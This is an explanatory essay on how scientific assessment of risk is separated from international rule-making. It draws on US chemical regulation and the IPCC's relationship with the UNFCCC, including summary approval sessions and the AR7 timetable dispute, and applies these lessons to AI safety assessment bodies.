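# Separating scientific assessment of AI risk from international rule-making

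## What scientific assessment is, and what can separate it from rule-making

A scientific assessment is a structured expert review of existing research, written to inform decisions. It produces no new research. Governments that face a shared risk often commission one before they negotiate, so that their delegations can debate what to do using the same account of the evidence. In climate policy, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the research, and states negotiate separately under a treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Artificial intelligence now has two international assessment efforts, the International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel, and governments have had to decide how separate each should be from rule-making.

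Rule-making here means that states negotiate and adopt treaties, standards or other commitments. Designers of assessment bodies use the term "insulation" for the protection provided by rules that keep governments and negotiators from shaping an assessment's content. Insulation may protect the science, but it may also reduce the assessment's influence on what governments discuss, agree to or do.

### One AI risk at three stages

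Suppose a university team wants to know whether a chatbot helps untrained people do dangerous biology. The team recruits 200 novices and gives half the chatbot and the other half only a search engine. It sets everyone harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a pathogen, and counts how many people in each group finish. This is research because it produces a new result.

A few years later a dozen such trials exist. Some used written quizzes instead of laboratory work, some tested models that companies have since replaced, and two contradict each other. An expert panel reads them all and weighs their methods. It concludes that current models improve novices' written plans and that the evidence on hands-on work is thin, and it reports low confidence about the models due next year. The panel has made an assessment, which took a good deal of judgement, without running any trials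 itself.

States then negotiate a treaty clause requiring any developer whose model raises novices' success rate by more than ten percentage points to restrict access to it and notify the other parties. This is rule-making, and the trials do not determine the ten-point threshold. The threshold depends on how the parties weigh a small chance of catastrophe against the model's value to medical students, and on who bears the burden. *Understanding Risk* (1996), a US National Academies study of how public agencies describe hazards, makes the general point. It says no amount of analysis can determine whether a 30 per cent lifetime cancer risk to one person is better or worse than a 15 per cent risk to two.

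### Relevant, neutral and prescriptive

Between the summary of the trials and the treaty clause lies a stretch of ground where experts can write about policy without making it. Three versions of one sentence about AI mark it out:

- Policy-neutral: "Some developers check users' identities before unlocking biology features, and others do not."
- Policy-relevant: "Identity checks before unlocking biology features would probably deter casual misuse, would do less against an organised group, and would slow some legitimate researchers."
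- Policy-prescriptive: "Governments should require identity checks before developers unlock biology features."

Policy-relevant writing addresses questions that decision-makers face, including the likely effects of different options. Prescriptive writing says which option they should choose. Neutral writing must not favour any policy, which requires more than avoiding prescription, because a text can favour a policy without ever saying "should". Even the first sentence in the list steers readers somewhat, because it makes identity checks the topic when the panel might have written about licensing or about screening orders for synthetic DNA.

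The National Academies committee of 1996 gave everyday examples of this. Studies of drunk driving that focus on drivers' behaviour draw attention away from the design of cars and roads. A standard statistical test starts from the assumption that an activity has no effect, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. Each practice slightly favours one side, though neither is bad science. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, went further, calling it a mistake to assume that scientists can give value-neutral recommendations even about the means of a policy, let alone its aims.

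A scientific assessment can also favour a policy without recommending one. The IPCC aims to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". New Economic Thinking's *The Role of the IPCC in Assessing Actionable Evidence for Climate Policymaking* presents an argument by Pollitt and colleagues that trying to meet this aim has produced a prescription anyway. They say nearly all the models behind the IPCC's scenarios treat any departure from a single global carbon price as a loss of efficiency. Whether or not they are right about carbon prices, the same problem can arise in any assessment that relies on models, because editors can remove explicit recommendations but not the assumptions built into the available models. A promise to be neutral is therefore harder to keep than a promise not to prescribe policy.

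### The American origin of the doctrine

The argument for separating scientific assessment from rule-making took much of its modern form in US chemical regulation. During the 1970s the federal government began new programmes to control substances that might cause cancer, and its decisions about saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde provoked bitter disputes. A history by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records that there had already been advice to analyse the health data on pesticides independently of the economic impact. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, and a bill before Congress both proposed going further and moving scientific work to a body outside the regulatory agencies.

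Congress asked for a study of the merits of separating scientific assessment from rule-making. The National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academies, responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. Its committee described risk assessment as using facts to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard. It described risk management as weighing policy alternatives and choosing among them, taking economic, social and political concerns into account.

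The Red Book, a report by a National Academies committee, recommended a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessment and management. It advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation, though people often remember it as the report that separated the two. The distinction was meant to protect trust. If economic or political considerations seem to affect how an agency reads the science, the assessment loses credibility and the eventual decision may lose legitimacy, even if no interference occurred.

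The committee looked at how four agencies organised their work and found no clear evidence that interference depended on how far scientists were separated administratively from policy staff. This was weak evidence either way, because the agencies also differed in their statutes, staff and history, and the committee admitted that any forecast about reorganisation was a matter of judgement. The drawbacks of separation were clearer. Assessors need to know which options are under consideration before they can calculate people's exposure under each, and officials need to hear directly how good the evidence is and how much the estimate depends on assumptions. A detached body would probably report later and follow its own priorities. The committee thought the main problem was sparse data, which reorganisation would not fix.

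The committee also did not believe that assessment could be free of policy. Its chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment* explains why, using the example of low doses. Experimenters give rodents high doses of a chemical, while regulators want to know the risk to humans at low doses. The largest experiment then on record, with 24,000 animals, could measure only the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1 per cent, but agencies often cared about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Several mathematical curves fitted the animal data about equally well but gave different estimates, sometimes widely different, for risks that small. Biological evidence could rule out some curves but could not always settle which one to use.

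The choice among the remaining curves is partly a policy choice, and the National Academies committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". It wanted agencies to settle them in advance, in written guidelines that would apply to every chemical and allow exceptions on scientific grounds. An official who wanted a particular product banned or spared would then find it harder to pick a curve to justify that decision. An AI panel faces a similar gap in evidence when it uses results from supervised volunteers doing harmless tasks to estimate what an attacker working in secret could do.

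D. Warner North, a member of the 1983 committee, conceded in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that agencies had arguably gone too far in keeping assessors and managers apart. He pointed out that the committee's report had "advocated conceptual distinction, not separation".

The 1996 committee then loosened the doctrine. It still thought the distinction was useful for shielding scientific work from political pressure, and for keeping the size of a risk separate from the cost of dealing with it. But it rejected a rigid sequence in which scientists finish their work and hand a summary to decision-makers. It thought circumstances had changed since 1983. Agencies now faced many problems where neither the question nor the options were obvious. Well-informed opponents had exposed gaps in official analyses, many of the people affected found official summaries incomprehensible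 or irrelevant, and trust in the agencies had fallen.

Two cases in *Understanding Risk* illustrate the committee's fear that scientific work can leave out questions that matter to a decision. In 1994 the EPA completed a $6 million, 2,000-page reassessment of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. It drew on perhaps $1 billion worth of research but left the scientific dispute about cancer unresolved. The committee doubted that resolving it would have helped much, because an official deciding on an incinerator permit has to consider many other chemicals, and harms other than cancer. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for the country's high-level nuclear waste, the government paid for many studies of leakage. Many opponents instead wanted to know whether the country needed a permanent store yet, and why it should go to a region that had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the nuclear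 test site. The committee concluded that an informed decision requires "getting the right science" as well as getting the science right, and that officials and the affected public therefore have to help frame the questions.

The committee went further and wanted such people involved at every step, including the final summary. That is harder to reconcile with protection from political pressure, and the committee left the balance to be decided case by case. Both reports also concern agencies with legal authority to decide. No such authority exists among states, and the governments that receive an assessment must also consent to any rule.

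### Six points where a line can run

Experts who work on the boundary between science and politics tend to treat it as obvious. None of the 18 IPCC experts interviewed for *Science for transformative change* (2024) explicitly defined science or politics, but all drew a clear line between the two. The American dispute suggests that there are several lines. A government can give up control of an assessment at one point and keep it at another. Six such points cover most of the differences between international bodies.

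1. Who sets the questions. Negotiators who write the terms of reference get answers they can use. They can also leave an awkward subject out.
2. Who appoints the experts. The 1983 committee was content for the head of an agency to appoint the scientists who would review that agency's work, provided that the public could nominate candidates and that none of the agency's own employees served. The aim was to stop the head from assembling a panel with a predetermined result.
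3. Who approves the text. Governments may simply receive a report, or comment on drafts, or hold a veto over the wording. In the 1983 scheme reviewers published a written critique, and the agency had no duty to obey it.
4. Whether the experts may make recommendations, or must stop at describing the options and their effects.
5. Who pays for the body and staffs it. A ministry that supplies the money and the secretariat has leverage even when it has no formal say over the text.
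6. Whose calendar it follows. The 1983 committee wanted reviews finished before an agency announced its plans, because agencies listen less afterwards. A report timed for a negotiation has the same advantage, at the price of a deadline that the science did not set.

The Red Book committee is a good test of the scheme because it was separate from government in its experts and text, but plainly not in its questions and money. Congress ordered the study and set its questions, and the committee's mandate excluded both the scientific issues in risk assessment and the broader questions of social policy. The Food and Drug Administration paid for the study, although it was one of the four agencies being studied. The National Research Council chose the members, who included people from universities, a chemical company and the car workers' union, and reviewed the text under its own procedure. The committee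 worked from October 1981 to January 1983. It was free to make recommendations and made ten.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Where each line between assessment and rule-making should run depends on what an assessment needs to have any effect. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, identified three requirements. Credibility is whether users believe the information meets scientific standards. Salience is whether it is relevant to their choices and available when they can use it. Legitimacy is whether they think the process is fair and has taken their interests and circumstances into account. All three depend on the audience's judgement, so a ministry in London may find an AI report credible, while one in Nairobi that wants to know about crop advice finds it irrelevant and a third government finds it illegitimate because its scientists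 were not invited to take part.

In their account, an assessment has to reach a threshold on all three, and a high score on one does not make up for failure on another. Their example of a failure of salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment. Its assessors pursued questions of little interest to its main audience, the parties to the biodiversity convention, which largely ignored it.

Steps to improve one quality of an assessment body often weaken another. If negotiators help set the questions, the answers become more useful but the science starts to look political. Excluding negotiators has the opposite effect. Selecting experts only by their standing in the field may protect credibility but leave whole regions unrepresented, and widening the membership to satisfy those regions can lead others to suspect that experts were chosen for political reasons. The research itself involves the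 same kind of trade-off. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* describes how researchers simplify a question until it suits a rigorous experiment, when it may no longer be the question a land manager has. Trials of novices using chatbots are open to the same objection.

These trade-offs are common but not inevitable. Adding scientists from developing countries to an assessment dominated by rich ones can bring in missing knowledge and better questions, and give more governments a stake in the result. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a later paper by the same group, mainly advises pursuing all three qualities at once. The evidence, which comes from a literature review, workshops and case studies of water, climate forecasting, farming research and fisheries, is suggestive at best. Cash and colleagues say they found no formula for balancing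 the qualities and do not claim to know where the thresholds lie, so the scheme is better at explaining failures than predicting them.

One of their cases does show the lines drawn in different places at once. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state water managers decide what they want to know about a shrinking aquifer, such as what would happen to it under a cap on pumping. Government and university scientists build the models and keep their own peer review. A local water manager and an agricultural adviser pass information between the two groups, and each is accountable both to users and to scientific or state institutions. Several water districts in Texas had no such arrangement. By the late 1990s their managers were ready to regulate pumping but lacked the information to persuade their constituents that it was worthwhile.

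## Climate: how the IPCC and the UNFCCC became two bodies

Climate policy has separated scientific assessment from rule-making since December 1990, when the UN General Assembly assigned a new committee to draft a treaty. For two years before that, governments had used the IPCC for both. Before the IPCC existed, the main international advice on climate change came from a few scientists whom no government had appointed.

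### The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases

In 1985 scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, agreed that the first half of the 21st century would bring a greater rise in global temperature than any in human history. They came mostly from rich countries and spoke for themselves, not for their governments. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation, had convened them. In July 1986 each of these organisations nominated two experts to a new Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases.

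The group was well insulated from governments and had little effect on them. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) lists its weaknesses: no budget, no specific mandate, and no duty to report even to its sponsors' governing bodies. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and one of the six members, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". The officials who would have to carry out any climate policy knew little about the group's work and had no say in its priorities.

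Another member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from a private foundation for two workshops in 1987, and most of his colleagues had little control over them. Governments took no part, but the participants still prescribed policy. They proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1 °C per decade and sea-level rise to between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade. Agrawala thinks that the scientific basis for such general thresholds was questionable, and that deciding which rate of change is tolerable was a value judgement scientists were not qualified to make.

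In mid-1987, the WMO's Executive Council asked for an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change. This was months before these workshops and a year before a 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions. Neither the workshops nor the conference could therefore have led governments to create the IPCC, although some participants later believed they had.

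The request came out of an argument inside the US government. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had just guided states to a convention on the ozone layer and wanted another on climate. He wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, to urge action, but the federal agencies could not agree on a reply. The Department of Energy would not accept the 1985 Villach report as grounds for a treaty because it was "not prepared by government officials". The department had been running its own assessment and competing for the same scientists. The White House thought the evidence inconclusive and any response expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty but first wanted governments to help settle the disputed science.

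An assessment run by governments suited all of them. The Department of Energy got its officials into the process, the White House gained time, and the two agencies that favoured a treaty got a step towards one. The United States and the WMO also reportedly wanted to stop Tolba from running climate policy as he had run ozone policy. Skodvin adds in *Origin and Design* that the United States probably wanted more control over any decision to cut emissions, since no political body yet existed for states to discuss it. The evidence on motives is thin in places because it rests largely on participants' memories, and Agrawala admits that much of the back-room design work remains obscure.

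Other governments had their own reasons to agree. Bolin told a colleague that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had played no part. The stakes were also higher than for ozone, because a serious response might mean restructuring whole economies' energy supply. The International Science Council, the successor to one of the Advisory Group's sponsors, says policymakers wanted a body "under the direct control of representatives appointed by each nation". The WMO and UNEP set up the IPCC on those terms in 1988, with states as its members.

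### A treaty on the panel's agenda

The WMO's 1987 request covered the size, timing and effects of climate change. In the summer of 1988 the WMO and UNEP expanded it to include possible responses. A few weeks before the IPCC first met, Malta introduced a draft resolution in the General Assembly that went much further. It called on the panel to make recommendations on policy responses, existing treaties and "elements for possible inclusion in a future international convention on climate". The Assembly adopted a resolution to this effect in December 1988.

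Delegates considered creating five working groups. At the first session, in November 1988, Tolba told them to have three: one on the science, one on impacts and one on response strategies. The panel included Malta's legal questions in the mandate of the response strategies group, Working Group III.

Working Group III was an assessment group in name only. Its chairman, Fred Bernthal, was a State Department official, and most of its members were lawyers and negotiators. The Bureau, the panel's steering committee, had told the other two groups to arrange peer review. It did not require this of Working Group III because it thought the group's members could not realistically be held to the standards of a scientific journal. Haas and McCabe, two political scientists whom Skodvin cites, report that the United States used the chairmanship to advertise its domestic efforts and to argue that further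 action was not urgent.

Skodvin nonetheless sees a benefit in Working Group III. It gave governments the only forum where they could rehearse a negotiation, and this may have kept their arguments out of the scientific working group. This is plausible but hard to test, because there was no comparable panel without a group like Working Group III.

Developing countries had more reason to object. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, attended the first session. That number had risen to 48 by August 1990, when the panel approved its first assessment. A fund for experts from developing countries helped, spending about $254,000 on 85 trips in 1989. The panel was still numerically a northern body. According to Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, several developing countries disliked the way the first report combined science and policy, and were wary of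 letting the IPCC become the main place where states worked out a climate regime.

In December 1990 the General Assembly, where every state had a seat, created the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee under its own authority. Jean Ripert of France, who had run the IPCC's committee on the participation of developing countries, chaired the new committee. The negotiating committee finished the text of the UNFCCC in May 1992, and governments began signing it at the Rio Earth Summit the following month.

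The countries that pressed for the split mainly wanted a fairer place to negotiate. Protecting the science was at most a secondary aim, though the science benefited. The panel adopted its first written principles in March 1991 (IPCC 2026), three months after the Assembly's decision. Working Group III stopped debating policy, and by 1995 it covered the "economic and social dimensions" of climate change. Mahony argues that the split strengthened the IPCC's view of itself as a scientific body.

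Mixing the two tasks for two years had some benefit. Ripert later said that many officials had learned about the problem because the IPCC's members were governments, and that this had made them more ready to negotiate. He thought this was key to the signing of the convention in 1992. He had worked in both bodies and was not a neutral judge, but the growth in attendance supports his view, and the Advisory Group had produced nothing comparable.

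In 1990 the UN General Assembly moved the climate negotiations out of the IPCC, but governments stayed in the panel. They still agree the outline of each report, nominate authors, approve the summary line by line, provide most of the money and set the publication dates. Assessment can be separated from rule-making at six points, and the 1990 decision firmly settled only one of them, that the IPCC would only describe options and their effects.

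### How the two bodies connect

The IPCC's governing principles (IPCC, 2013) commit it to work "in support of" the UNFCCC process but require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy". On the treaty's side, the main link is the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA). Despite its name, SBSTA consists of government delegates, and any party to the treaty can attend. It receives the IPCC's reports, questions their authors and drafts conclusions for the parties' annual conference, the COP, but does not assess research itself. Its delegates turn scientific findings into diplomatic text and have no power to alter the reports.

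Some IPCC work passes almost directly into rules. IPCC experts write the methods for calculating national greenhouse gas emissions, and countries must use them when they report to the UNFCCC. The obligation comes from the UNFCCC parties' decision to adopt the methods, and the IPCC could not have imposed it.

The treaty's central aim has been harder to handle, because the parties undertook to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate without saying how much warming is dangerous. That depends partly on what people value, so IPCC authors have tried to provide evidence for a judgement without making it. For the third assessment, in 2001, they drew a diagram known as the "burning embers", whose bars change colour as different kinds of harm grow with temperature. A US government reviewer objected that merely implying there was enough evidence to judge what is dangerous came too close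 to prescribing policy. Others complained that the bars showed danger starting at too high a temperature. When the fourth assessment returned to the subject, a German reviewer wanted closer attention to 2 °C, which politicians were starting to treat as a limit, while an American reviewer found the chapter close to "theological".

Mahony concludes from such disputes that the boundary has no internationally accepted definition, and that scientists and governments renegotiate it in each report. The two institutions have separate mandates and, on paper, separate memberships, but a government that loses an argument about the boundary in one can raise it again in the other.

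### The 1.5 °C report

The parties to the UNFCCC can also put a question to the IPCC by inviting a special report, as they did in Paris in December 2015. Small island states had argued for years that they could not survive 2 °C of warming, and the Paris Agreement committed countries to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. In the decision adopting the agreement, the parties invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming and on the emission pathways that would keep to that limit.

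Few researchers had studied such a low limit, because until then few governments had taken it seriously. The negotiators chose the subject and the deadline, and gave modellers a reason to produce studies in time for the panel to assess them. Their invitation made the report more relevant to governments but risked making the panel look less independent. It did not dictate the findings, which were uncomfortable for the governments that had asked. The report, which the panel approved in South Korea in October 2018, found that global carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

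Two months later the parties met in Katowice, Poland, for that year's COP. SBSTA had a draft text that would "note" the report. The Maldives, speaking for the small island states, proposed to "welcome" it instead, and a large majority of countries agreed. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused. American officials said they were willing to thank the scientists, but welcoming the report would imply endorsing it. SBSTA works by consensus, so four objections were enough to block agreement, and the chair closed the item without a conclusion.

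All four countries were also members of the panel that had approved the report's summary by consensus in October. As members of both bodies, they could accept the text as an account of the evidence and then decline to give it any standing in the negotiations. To avoid their objection, the final decision at Katowice welcomed the report's "timely completion". In June 2019 SBSTA ended its discussion with a short text that thanked the IPCC and omitted the emissions figures.

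The quarrel over one verb did little to limit the report's influence. Governments, companies and campaigners adopted net zero by 2050 as a target, and at the 2021 COP in Glasgow the parties wrote the 45 per cent figure into their decision. School strikes and cheaper renewable energy were also changing climate politics in those years, so the report does not deserve all the credit. But the figure came from the report, and opponents at Katowice could not change it there because the text belonged to the IPCC.

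### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The parties to the Paris Agreement review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", which is meant to inform the next round of national pledges. The first ended in 2023 and drew on the IPCC's sixth assessment. The second ends at COP33, in late 2028. IPCC assessments take about seven years, so the two schedules do not stay aligned.

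The panel anticipated the problem and in 2017 considered shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for each stocktake. The task group that studied these options reached deadlock (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

The question returned in January 2024, at the first substantive meeting of the seventh assessment cycle, along with an invitation from the UNFCCC to align the new reports with the second stocktake. Talks ran through Friday night into Saturday morning and ended without agreement on dates, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024). Governments agreed on the outlines of all three main reports in February 2025, and the authors started work. But governments failed to agree on a timetable at six in-person sessions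 in a row. They had settled the equivalent plans for the fifth and sixth assessments with little difficulty.

The small island states, the least developed countries and most developed countries want all three reports out in 2028. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among those resisting. At the sixth session, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates reduced seven proposals to four.

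| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The camps disagree mainly about the reports on impacts and on mitigation, which bear most directly on who should do what and who needs help, and hardly at all about the physical science. Even under the early options, those two reports would come too late for the stocktake's technical phase, which closes in June 2028. Ministers would have them at COP33, but the experts doing the preparatory work would not have them in time. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing everything by April 2028, but that plan was dropped within the week.

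India's delegates said they were concerned about scientists in developing countries, who need time to take part properly. They also argued that the IPCC exists to inform the world about climate change, not to serve one treaty procedure. Saudi Arabia pointed to overlapping reviews, crowded approval sessions and governments with small staffs. These objections have some merit, because the panel chose its authors only in August 2025, which would give them less than three years for work that normally takes longer.

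But most of the countries with the smallest staffs are on the other side. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting reports that an envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty". Saudi Arabia and Russia export oil and gas and have an obvious interest in a stocktake without a fresh report on cutting emissions. Kenya has no such interest, and its delegates have raised inclusion throughout, so it would be unfair to treat the whole argument as a cover for delay. Developing countries made a similar complaint about the IPCC in 1990, when they were far more united.

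The panel's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the Addis Ababa session on its last evening. Delegates had also failed to agree a budget, and the panel could have had to stop work at the end of the year. They resumed online and, early on 4 December 2026, approved a 2027 budget of $11.7 million, according to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*. They postponed the timetable decision until a meeting in Singapore in March. The panel announced that work could continue on all its planned reports. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the working group on physical science, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

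Skea had warned in April that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments chose the dates before the end of 2026. If he was right, the December postponement has largely given the objectors what they wanted without a decision in their favour. When members cannot reach consensus on a procedural question, the panel's principles apply the WMO's General Regulations, which allow a vote that could override a few holdouts. The panel has still kept to consensus, presumably because governments that lost a vote on the timetable could hold up the summaries.

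Governments that wanted to weaken the link between the assessment and the negotiations could do so without interfering with any scientific finding. They could use the schedule, which the 1990 split had left under their control.

### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including both the IPCC and the UNFCCC. In the memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), he gave the same reason for all 66, that membership was contrary to US interests, and did not distinguish between bodies that assess research and bodies in which states take on commitments.

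The two exits differ considerably in law. A party can leave the UNFCCC by giving the UN Secretary-General a year's written notice, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the United States is due to leave in 2027. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026. The Senate approved the UNFCCC unanimously in 1992, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether a president can withdraw from such a treaty alone, though most American lawyers think one can.

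The IPCC has no exit procedure. Any member of the UN or the WMO can take part, so a government that wants to leave stops attending, nominating authors and paying. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal explains that the United States had been doing this for a year before the memorandum. In February 2025 it missed a session of the panel for the first time since 1988. NASA cancelled its contract to run the support unit for the working group on mitigation. It also abolished the post of chief scientist, held by Kate Calvin, who co-chaired that group.

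The panel's separate status partly protected its authors. IPCC rules allow experts to take part as individuals, and bodies other than governments can nominate them. The US government put nobody forward for the seventh assessment, but other institutions did, and Carbon Brief counted 55 authors with American affiliations across the three reports. Universities and charities have been raising money for their travel. A negotiating body could not have replaced a missing country in this way, because individual academics cannot commit the United States to anything.

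Separating the two bodies did not protect the IPCC's funding. The United States has supplied about 30 per cent of voluntary contributions in the panel's history, roughly $67 million and more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor, the European Union. It gave nothing in 2025. Other countries made up the difference when the first Trump administration cut funding in 2017, but by October 2025 the panel was warning of an "accelerating decline" in contributions generally. The UNFCCC secretariat, which relied on the United States for about 22 per cent of its core budget, has the same problem, and philanthropists led by Michael Bloomberg have promised to cover the American share.

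By staying away, the US government has also given up its say over the wording of the seventh assessment. A later administration could recover it by sending a delegation to the panel's next session. Rejoining the treaty would take 90 days from a formal application, and legal scholars disagree about whether the Senate would have to vote again.

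## Climate: governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line

IPCC authors spend years writing a report, mostly apart from the governments that commissioned it. In the final week, the two groups meet to go through the Summary for Policymakers sentence by sentence. Most ministers and journalists rely on this summary because it is about 30 pages long, while a working group's full report runs to more than 1,000. Governments moved the treaty talks out of the panel in 1990, but many of the same disagreements return during the approval week.

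### From the outline to the final draft

Every report starts with a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline of chapters and topics. Under the IPCC's procedures (2011), member governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree its scope, schedule and budget. Delegates argue over the outline's vocabulary, even though it contains no findings, because it limits what the report's authors will be asked to cover. *Processes* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), in a collection of studies of the panel's work, reports that some delegates have opposed including the term "fossil fuel" or any mention of national pledges under the Paris Agreement. In *Delays and Disagreements*, Merner (2025), an observer from the Union of Concerned Scientists, described similar bargaining at the Hangzhou session that settled the outlines for the seventh assessment, and said it had weakened the scientific language.

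Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and each working group's bureau, which governments elect, chooses among them. The bureau has to aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and genders, and a mix of people with and without IPCC experience. A chapter team should normally include at least two people from developing countries.

The authors' first draft goes to outside experts, usually for eight weeks. The second goes to experts and governments, and each government sends back a single set of comments. Authors have to consider every comment but can reject it if they give reasons, and the panel publishes the drafts, comments and replies once the report is finished. Review editors check that the authors have dealt fairly with the comments and that real controversies appear in the text. Leclerc's *Procedures* traces this role to 1996, when several American scientists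 accused lead authors of breaking the rules to play down sceptical views.

Governments comment once more, in writing, on the summary alone. By then the authors know which sentences are likely to cause trouble. Some soften or drop them in advance, and others prepare a defence. The 2013 summary on physical science was to include a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that humanity can emit while keeping warming below a given level. *Changing climate change*, a study of how that idea entered the report, describes authors who had heard that some governments disliked it and made sure they could support each sentence in the chapter. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage, which was among the last to be approved.

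### Who can change what

The IPCC's member governments "approve" a report's summary line by line. They "accept" the chapters without debating the wording, agreeing that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced. A synthesis report, which combines the working groups' findings, also has a longer text that governments "adopt" section by section.

According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), governments accept the chapters only after they have approved the summary. From then on, authors can make more than minor edits to a chapter only to keep it consistent with the summary, and they must list these changes in writing. Few such changes should be needed, because the authors have already had to confirm that each approved sentence agrees with the chapters.

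An approval session usually lasts about a week, or two when it is online. Staff project the text on a screen, and the experts who wrote each passage sit on the podium and explain the evidence. Delegates propose changes, and the experts say whether the chapters support them. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. If delegates cannot agree, the chair sends the objectors to a "huddle" in a corridor, or to a contact group led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country.

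Delegates can reword, move, qualify or cut a sentence, or add material from the chapters. Formally, the authors are only consulted, but according to De Pryck and Hulme, the panel could not override them on a point of substance without severe damage to its reputation. Authors can usually keep out a false sentence by objecting that it contradicts the chapters. They have much less power to stop delegates from cutting a true one, because a deletion doesn't contradict anything in the chapters.

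As a last resort, the summary's authors can threaten to resign. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

When disagreements cannot be resolved, the IPCC's governing principles call for differing views on science to appear in the document and differing views on policy or procedure to appear in the record of the meeting. Within the chapters, authors must also record any scientifically valid view that they cannot reconcile with the consensus, as the panel's chair, Skea (2025), restated in a talk.

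Governments seldom want their dissent printed. At a session in Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia repeatedly objected to a passage on the human influence on climate, but dropped its objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. The threat of a footnote therefore works best against a lone objector. Several large countries objecting together have less to fear from a footnote, and can hold out until the others agree to delete the disputed text.

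Every government has the same formal rights in an approval session, but few use them much. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, counted delegates at five sessions on synthesis reports. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one, 104 sent a single delegate on average, and one person cannot follow two contact groups at once. She also counted the interventions that the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service, recorded when governments approved the sixth assessment's three main summaries. The EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 per cent of them. Fourteen countries supplied 60 per cent of the people who drafted the summaries of the fifth and sixth assessments. Hughes argues that approval gives developing countries their main opportunity to challenge an account written largely by scientists from rich countries. Three Caribbean states, with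 few authors of their own, made 6 per cent of the interventions and often spoke in support of the authors.

### What happens to the text

Some changes concern a single word. In 1995, after two days of debate, delegates changed an "appreciable" human influence on climate to a "discernible" one, according to *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*. In 2021, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the statement that humans have warmed the planet. The authors insisted on keeping the word, and it stayed after delegates agreed to replace "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land". In 2022, Saudi Arabia asked at least seven times to add "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions, which would allow fossil fuels to be burned with carbon capture. In 2023, Finland wanted the synthesis summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause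 of climate change, but EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that the line was left out after Saudi Arabia resisted.

Such stories do not show how typical these changes are. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) is the most systematic attempt to find out. It compares the draft that governments received for comment with the approved text for each of the eight summaries in the fourth and fifth assessments. All eight grew, by between 17 and 53 per cent. The average length for the fifth assessment rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

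One study classified by purpose all 886 revisions to the summary of the IPCC's 2014 report on impacts and adaptation. IPCC authors made 598 before the approval session, in response to written comments, and the other 288 came during it. Authors working alone mostly improved clarity and scientific rigour. During the session, changes to make the text more relevant to policy were more common (15 per cent of purposes, against 6 per cent beforehand), as were added examples. Readability tests gave mixed results. On a standard score based on word and sentence length, half of the summaries studied became easier to read and half harder.

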